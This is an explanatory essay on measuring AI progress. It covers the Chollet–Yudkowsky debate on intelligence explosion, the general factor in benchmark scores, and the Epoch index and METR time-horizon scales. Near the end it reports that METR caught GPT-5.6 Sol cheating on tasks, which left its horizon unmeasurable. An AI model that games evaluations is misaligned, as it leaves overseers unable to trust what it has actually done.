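An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems until machines far exceed human ability. Chollet argued against it in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He held that intelligence is situational: it depends on a brain together with its body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it without limit. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

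Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing when we average over every possible problem. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people are specialised for human life as an octopus is for its own. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives full weight to worlds without any patterns, while in our world the past is a guide to the future. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next throw is:

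(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance that the next flip is heads. The rule is no help with a fair coin, but it adapts to a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. People are more general still, because they also notice patterns such as alternating heads and tails. Yudkowsky is right on this point, since one mind can be far more general than another without being able to solve every logically possible problem.

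Chollet also argued that brains need a culture. He cited reports of children who grew up without human contact and never learned to speak, and noted that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had little to learn from. Henrich gives culture a similar role in explaining the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some experience but denied that it must take long to acquire. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing itself, without data from human games, and within three days it played far better than any person.

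That shows a machine doesn't always have to start with human knowledge to surpass it. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the winner is always clear. A system learning laboratory work has to wait for cells to grow. Chollet's point still holds for tasks like this, where experience is slow or expensive to get.

He also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they mostly don't. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made a related argument that separates intelligence from power.) Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too similar for this to show much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer that no human could. This step of the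 argument fails because we can't infer the limit for machines from differences among people.

The argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Chollet claimed that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, because so much depends on tools and institutions. He added that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts hold it back. Yudkowsky disputed the claim about brains but accepted that speeding up one part brings a less than proportional gain. He suggested that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. So they disagree mainly about how much bottlenecks slow progress. The figures on software releases support Chollet's view for recent tools, but they can't show that people will continue to do some stages of the work.

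The last step in Chollet's argument was that self-improving systems, such as science, progress linearly or level off. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the world economy, which has grown exponentially. It refutes the general rule, but growth of a few percent a year is not an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow a single AI system.

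Neither of them had evidence about machines that build their own tools, but there is now some evidence. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, it wrote maze solvers, planners and other small programs for the games it was playing. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had leading models write a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with it and revise it twice. Scores across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Even after a strong result, the revisions did not reliably carry over to other games or preserve what the harness could already do. Two rounds of revision are too few to show what more rounds would achieve.

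Chollet was right that a system's ability depends on its surroundings and that bottlenecks can slow self-improvement. This doesn't make an intelligence explosion impossible, because a system that can build some of its own tools can change the surroundings it depends on. How far this could go is an empirical question.

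## Is there one general ability behind AI test scores?

Judging a model's overall capability from one score assumes that abilities rise and fall together. AI models' scores on different tests do correlate, even more closely than people's. This does not establish that one underlying ability causes the correlation, and the pattern no longer holds when researchers put people and models on the same scale.

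### Spearman's general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he called g. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's results on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor, one statistical dimension behind many tests, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in their scores.

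One way to look for such a dimension is principal component analysis. Suppose that five invented models take three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Picture puzzles | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 10 | −29 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 20 | −23 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | +11 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 40 | +23 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 30 | +18 |

To get the last column, we first subtract each test's average, which is 50 for mathematics and coding and 30 for puzzles. Model E is then 20 points above average in mathematics, 10 above in coding and exactly average at puzzles. (Analysts usually rescale the tests as well, but these three already have the same spread.) The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three results that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win. Here the answer is:

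general score = 0.60 × mathematics + 0.60 × coding + 0.54 × puzzles

Model E gets 0.60 × 20 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.54 × 0 = 18.

We can measure variation by squaring each model's distance from the average and adding up the squares. Each of the three tests contributes 1,000, for a total of 3,000. The squares of the general scores add up to about 2,340, so this first component accounts for 78% of the variation. A second component, which contrasts puzzles with the other two tests, accounts for 15%, and a third, which contrasts mathematics with coding, accounts for the remaining 7%.

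One number per model therefore preserves most of the information in this table, but it doesn't show that model C is much better at puzzles than model E, which ranks higher.

The method always produces a first component, even from unrelated scores, and in a small sample that component can explain much of the variance by chance. Researchers check for this by shuffling each test's scores among the models, which removes any real relation between the tests, and repeating the analysis. Krakauer (2026) did this with eight models and four tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and in one shuffle in twenty the first component explained 61% or more of the variance.

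### A pattern in the scores and a cause behind them

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that made people do well or badly on tests, but test scores can be correlated without it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them. According to a later theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn history. On either account, the general factor summarises people's abilities without causing them, just as a price index summarises prices.

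Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains the causal view of measurement with a ruler. A table's length causes the reading on the ruler, and similarly a test measures an ability only if differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. Psychologists who develop tests try to establish this by ruling out other explanations for the scores. Most people who build benchmarks seem to rely instead on collecting enough questions to represent a skill. But a skill such as mathematical reasoning applies in too many situations to list, so nobody can prove that a set of questions covers it.

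AI models' scores on different tests may be correlated for several reasons that don't apply to people. Most language models learn from much the same internet text, newer ones tend to be trained with more compute, and developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once. Any of these could produce a general factor in the scores even if the models have no single general ability.

### How strong the factor is in AI models

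Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models whose results were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in March 2024. Many were near-copies, so they removed models until 591 fairly distinct ones remained. They then applied factor analysis to the models' results on 12 tests. This method is related to principal component analysis but allows for errors specific to each test.

Others have used different models and tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also ran a factor analysis, on data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did the same with a large set of openly available models and the 19 tasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Krakauer used principal component analysis on well-known models from the large developers, as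 did Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* on the data behind its index. All of them found one dominant dimension:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variation that tests share) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
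| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a narrow set of tests makes the factor look stronger. Krakauer's five tests all consist of written questions or short programming problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks, including some in which a model plays a game, watches a video or operates a computer. Epoch AI also filled gaps in its data with estimates based on similar cases.

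The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study were narrow too. Nine of the 12 came from the same collection of exam questions, and none involved pictures or spatial reasoning. They point out that this narrowness can't explain the whole difference from people, because the correlation between their tests averaged 0.73, while the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Some of the remaining gap may come from more precise measurement. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so chance affects its score less. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

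They had also expected the tests to fall into four groups that psychologists recognise in people: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. That model failed, and apart from the general factor they found only one smaller factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading. They call the general factor an "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or learned achievement. Chollet draws much the same distinction between intelligence and skill.

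Larger models generally scored higher on the factor, with a correlation of 0.54 between score and number of parameters. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters and slower after that. Size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in general ability, so other things, such as training data, must also matter.

Kearns suspects that the apparent general ability largely reflects model size. In his data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

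Kearns's results also show that the number of factors depends on how we express the scores. With ordinary percentages, he found one dominant factor. He then converted the scores to a logarithmic scale of odds, on which a step from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a step from 50% to 51%. On that scale he found two factors of similar size, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The change of scale probably explains most of this difference. Kearns presents it as a benefit of including model size in the analysis, but he got nearly the same two factors on the new scale without including size. Neither scale is obviously right, and the number of abilities we attribute to models shouldn't depend on which one we choose.

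### How release dates inflate the agreement

Part of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose five models from 2023 and five from 2026 take two tests. Every 2026 model beats every 2023 model on both tests, but within each year, the models' order on one test is the reverse of their order on the other. The rank correlation across all ten models is still about 0.5. Someone choosing between the 2026 models would be misled if they treated the two tests as measures of the same thing.

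Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on about 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests that a model's score on a coding test predicts its mathematics score almost as well as its score on another coding test. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will correlate more highly if they cover models released over a long period. One benchmark includes models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

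Krakauer estimated how much general progress over time inflates the factor. For each test, he predicted each model's score from its release date, then analysed only how far the actual score fell above or below the prediction. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. After he removed its effect, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77% and all the correlations remained positive, so general progress inflates the factor but doesn't fully explain it.

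Krakauer limited the effect in another way, by comparing models released at about the same time on four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the following six months. It accounted for 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose while developers were all building larger models in the same way, then fell as they began to specialise.

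The last step of this decline is very weak evidence. Shuffled scores for eight models reached 61% fairly often, and the last group has only four models, which leaves even more room for chance. Krakauer admits that he can't test that group's result statistically. The earlier fall rests on groups of seven or eight models and could have at least one other explanation. Models were nearing full marks on some of the older tests, and when almost all of them score close to 100%, the small remaining differences are a poor measure of ability. The decline might be real, but establishing it would take many more models and harder tests.

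### "Deep" or "contingent"?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same test scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay to improve every ability.

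AI ability has looked narrow at some times and general at others. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text, and they beat specialised programs at many language tasks they hadn't been trained for.

The second component in Epoch AI's data is weak evidence for the contingent world. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks that involve operating a computer or working through many steps, relative to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other work with many steps, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component is only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI doesn't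 treat it as strong evidence.

Krakauer also looks for specialisation under the general factor. After subtracting each model's general score, he found that results in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still went together, as did results in school mathematics and coding, while most other pairs had negative correlations. He takes this to mean that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The general score gives the five tests almost equal weight, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, that alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two groups may be real, but the link between competition mathematics and science almost disappeared from one period to the next.

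Epoch AI suggests that a better way to tell the two worlds apart would be to find an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and check whether it follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with patients: pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Models' average results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But results on the picture version of the pattern puzzles alone correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With only ten models, either figure could be fairly inaccurate. We also can't be sure that a test is new to a model, since developers rarely disclose everything they trained it on.

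The answer matters because the general factor is useful mainly for predicting results on tests a model hasn't taken. In the deep world, a model with a high index score will probably be good at unfamiliar tasks too. In the contingent world, that prediction holds for tasks developers are paying to improve but may fail for the rest. Progress could still be broad, but Epoch AI notes that it would continue only as long as developers had the money and data to keep working on everything.

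### Adding people to the scale

All of these results compare models with one another. On a single scale, a test-taker with more ability should do better on every test, but comparisons between people and models don't fit this pattern. Average people get about 77% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and three volunteers got nearly everything right on a test about physics in pictures. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, capable people from other fields score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models have done well in science and poorly on the puzzles. Whether a single scale ranks those models above or below ordinary people, it will be wrong about either the puzzles or the science.

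People and models can also fail at different parts of the same task. Haznitrama and colleagues report that people solve about 81% of the pattern puzzles shown as pictures but only about 44% when letters and other symbols replace the shapes, while models do better with the symbols. In the search for hidden tokens, the player opens boxes one at a time and must avoid returning to those already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received the same information as text.

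In August 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one dimension to four, with nine groups of people included alongside the models. These groups ranged from average people to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark has four weights that represent how much it draws on each ability. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

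| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | visual and abstract puzzles | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | graduate science questions, research-level mathematics | above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | long software tasks, freelance work | about level with skilled generalists |
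| Legacy QA | older question-answering tests | unknown, since nobody has run these tests on recent models |

Every model released since 2023 scores above all the human groups on the science axis, because the benchmarks reward remembering facts from a whole field and even a person with a doctorate knows only part of one. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can do research.

The researchers tested the four-axis model by leaving out some scores and predicting them from the rest. It did far better than the one-axis version and also better than a three-axis version. This is good evidence that a single number omits real differences when the scale includes people.

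It is much weaker evidence for these four axes in particular. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores for estimating four abilities. The researchers' first runs of the model produced different sets of axes, so they had to add two assumptions to get a consistent answer. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and that committees are at least as good as their members. The second is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the one before. Both are reasonable as rough guides, but an expert chemist may well be no better than anyone else at visual puzzles. The second also builds in some of the general progress over time that should have come from the data alone.

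Ten runs agreed on the axes, but four of them placed the human groups differently, mainly by putting people much lower on Agentic Capabilities. These four explain the scores as well as the other six, but they put the leading models below average people on Fluid Intelligence, while the others put them above. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the best models have overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles. More tests of people would help, especially on long practical tasks, for which the analysis included only a handful of human results.

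Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead choose the abilities in advance. In Krakauer's summary, they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score a system on a profile of abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and visual processing below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

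A profile can reveal weaknesses that a general factor can't. The factor comes from differences between models, so a skill that every model lacks has no effect on it. If no model could remember anything from one day to the next, the models' other scores might still rise and fall together perfectly. For the same reason, a strong general factor doesn't mean that models are close to human ability, because a group of very weak models could have one too.

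The abilities in the profile come from studies of people, however, and machines' abilities may not divide up in the same way. Ilić and Gignac looked for four groups of abilities from this theory and couldn't separate them in language models. That doesn't matter much if the purpose is to find out which human abilities a machine still lacks. But turning the profile back into a single figure requires deciding how much each ability counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to that step.

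## What does a higher score or a longer time horizon tell us?

If one model scores higher than another on a fair test, it is probably better at whatever the test covers. Whether the scores also show how much better depends on the kind of scale they use. Claims that AI progress is accelerating, or that a new model is a big leap, require a stronger kind of scale than most AI tests provide.

### Order, equal steps and a true zero

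An ordinal scale gives only an order. Someone who sorts three baths into cool, warm and hot knows which is hottest, but not whether the step from cool to warm is as big as the one from warm to hot. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 0 °C is only the point at which water freezes, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. On this scale, 10 °C is about 283 and 20 °C is about 293, so 20 °C is only about 3.5% hotter.

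A claim that progress is accelerating compares the gain in one period with the gain in the next, so it makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 40 on a test. The gains are 10 and then 20, which looks like acceleration. If we replace each score with its logarithm to base 2, we get about 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, and progress looks steady. Both versions put the models in the same order, so if the scores measure only order, neither version is more correct. A claim that capability doubles every few months also requires a scale with a true zero, because doubling is a ratio.

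A benchmark score is on a ratio scale if we only want to count right answers. But Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. The same gain in score can also matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task. An autopilot is useless until it is right almost every time, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. But a system that made scientific breakthroughs could transform the world even if it usually failed.

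### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its units

The Epoch Capabilities Index now combines 41 benchmarks. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have taken them all, and 20% on a hard benchmark may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Epoch AI works out which benchmarks are harder from the models that have taken several of them. The method is item response theory, which infers the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty together from the pattern of scores. In its simplest form, the index's formula is:

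score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With α = 1, the formula gives:

| C − D | Expected score | Gain from the row above |
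|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |

A model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so they are three units apart. Under the formula, the 7-point rise from 88% to 95% is also the same gain in capability as the 23-point rise from 27% to 50%.

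That equality comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is the usual one. With a straight line, every percentage point would count the same, and the step from 88% to 95% would be less than a third as large as the step from 27% to 50%. Lewis notes that the paper behind the index also tried a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, which fitted the data about as well (the two R² values were 0.864 and 0.868).

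The choice of curve affects the gaps between neighbouring models more than the overall trend. Lewis found that even replacing each model's index value with its rank gives a similar graph, since the two correlate at about 0.97. But ranks would measure progress poorly, because a company could add a hundred steps to the graph by releasing a hundred slightly improved models.

The units would mean more if every benchmark had the same α, because one extra unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by the same amount on all of them. Elo ratings in chess work like this, so a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64% against any opponent. AI benchmarks differ too much in α for that. Even if they didn't, the index would still measure only how well models answer benchmark questions, which isn't the same as being good at mathematics, for example. Chess ratings hardly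 have this problem, since being good at chess is more or less the same as winning games.

Epoch AI agrees that an index value means nothing by itself. It set the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. But it calls the scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

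An early version of the index gives some reason to doubt the claim about impressiveness. It put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. The paper behind the index suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that the data on early models were too sparse. Either could be true, but nobody has an independent measure of capability to check the gaps against, so we have to accept the curve to treat the steps as equal.

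### From human task times to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses the time a task takes a person as an outside reference for its measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from looking up a fact to training a small program. Skilled engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in all, and METR combines the times of the successful attempts into one length for the task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

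AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually eight times each, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the model's time horizon. This is the index's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, except that α is now a property of the model and describes how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

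If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h ÷ t. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. In practice, the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works, which METR ignores.

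The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. In a March review of its method, METR (2026) said that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so it has little data on where the best models start to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. By May, METR was reporting "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because so few of its tasks are that long.

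The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Its March review suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high, and this would make the best models' horizons look too long.

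A few tasks can also change the result. Without the tasks METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop raised the suspicion that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at the few public tasks that involve optimising code.

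Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, caused a different problem. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts, as Research & Development World reports:

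| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts threw away data from some of the most informative tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may understate what it could do if it had to work honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. We can't use them to rank Sol either, because it comes out level with Opus 4.6 or far ahead of it depending on which figure we use.

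### Is twice the horizon twice the capability?

Time has a true zero, so a doubled horizon means tasks that are twice as long. But Lewis objects to treating capability as proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, but any steady doubling leads to similar conclusions. If the horizon doubles every six months, it grows more in the latest seven months than in all of history before them.

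On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 1.3 doublings longer than Opus 4.5's, and Opus 4.5's is about 6.2 doublings longer than GPT-4's four minutes. This scale seems to match most people's impression of how the models compare much better than a linear one does.

Lewis thinks the logarithm suits human task times better too. He proposes that the time a person needs grows roughly as:

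time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Each equal step in difficulty then multiplies the time by the same amount. Psychologists commonly use models of this form to study response times. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables may take ten times as long over a multiplication as an adult, but we wouldn't call the adult ten times better at maths. If Lewis is right, horizons could grow exponentially while AI models' ability improved steadily. The share of METR's tasks that the same models complete also rises at a fairly even pace, and every extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

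Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on a graph of the index and a steeply rising curve on a graph of the time horizon, so the two measures agree more closely than their graphs suggest.

Lewis admits that taking the logarithm is partly a matter of taste. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone interested in the value of the work might reasonably say that a task is worth twice as much if it takes twice as long.

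Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal steps in the logarithm of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 models, letting difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of rising in a straight line with the logarithm. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

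Nguyen and Fithian also use the logistic curve, but the flat stretch doesn't depend on it. If success rates barely change between 2 and 30 minutes, no other curve would turn that into a large step. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both measures show faster progress from about 2024, but their agreement may not be strong evidence for it. Lewis suspects that they share a distortion, because both join easier tests to harder ones.

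METR's tasks come mainly from two collections, one of 66 very short tasks, each a single step of software work, and one of 157 longer tasks. Suppose a long task has 100 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 13% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37%, so a one-point gain on the short tasks becomes a much larger gain on the long ones. Steady progress would then look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks and begun to complete the long ones. METR's formula can't correct for this because its α describes the model, not the collection of tasks.

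Epoch AI's formula gives each benchmark its own α, so it can in principle allow for tests that separate models more sharply. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have an α about 1.5 times as high, on average, as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time, so the index may have tilted toward what those models do best. WeirdML, a benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation.

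But Lewis himself says the explanation is far from proven. The new benchmarks may distinguish more sharply between models, and the formula may have allowed for that correctly. Reasoning models also changed how AI systems work, so a real acceleration that year wouldn't be surprising. The two graphs would look much the same whether or not the acceleration was real.

METR used similar reasoning in November 2026, when it reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and describes the progress in terms of Epoch's index. Changing the index's zero point or unit would not affect a factor of two, but stretching some parts of the scale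 more than others would.

METR's staff have warned people not to read too much into the time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that one of them, David Rein, stressed that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy. METR's March review found that most reasonable changes to the analysis give results within the published confidence intervals. One reader told Lewis that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Lewis answers that people who give up the literal reading still say that AI is "on an exponential", which makes sense only if the distances on the graph mean something.

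### Decisions that need only an order or a threshold

Many decisions don't depend on the size of the gap between two models. A customer choosing between them needs to know which does the job better. A safety team needs to know whether a model can carry out a particular attack. If tests show that it can, the team can add protections without deciding whether the model is twice as dangerous as the last one. Universities use exam marks in the same way, to rank candidates and decide who passes.

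People can sometimes also rank gaps without a unit. Lewis's example is democracy: the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Judgments like this could show that AI progress had sped up, if the later advance were obviously larger, but not that its pace had doubled.

A threshold still needs justification. Someone who says AI will replace office workers once its time horizon reaches a month has to explain why month-long test tasks resemble a month at work. Lewis therefore prefers specific questions with their own evidence. To judge whether AI seriously threatens computer security, for example, one can look at incidents, insurance premiums and newly discovered vulnerabilities. For a broad summary, he thinks economic figures are the least bad choice, because what customers will pay for a better model shows what it is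 worth to them. However, these figures tend to come too late to serve as a warning.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

Even a ranking depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well the test measures the ability it is said to measure. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, shows how construct validity can fail. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to fix it, and hidden tests check the result.

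In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A test can do this if, for example, it requires a function name that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

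The auditors chose problems that models had failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the total. The two faults are also worse together, because a good programmer who had never seen the problems would lose marks on the faulty tests, while a model that had memorized the published solutions could pass them. Near the top of the table, a model might score higher only because it memorized more solutions.

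METR reduces the risk of leaks by keeping most of its tasks private, but the tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* takes several of the differences from METR's own paper. A program has to be able to mark the answers, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. The model never has to work with or against anyone else, it seldom has to save a scarce resource, and its mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace most office workers.

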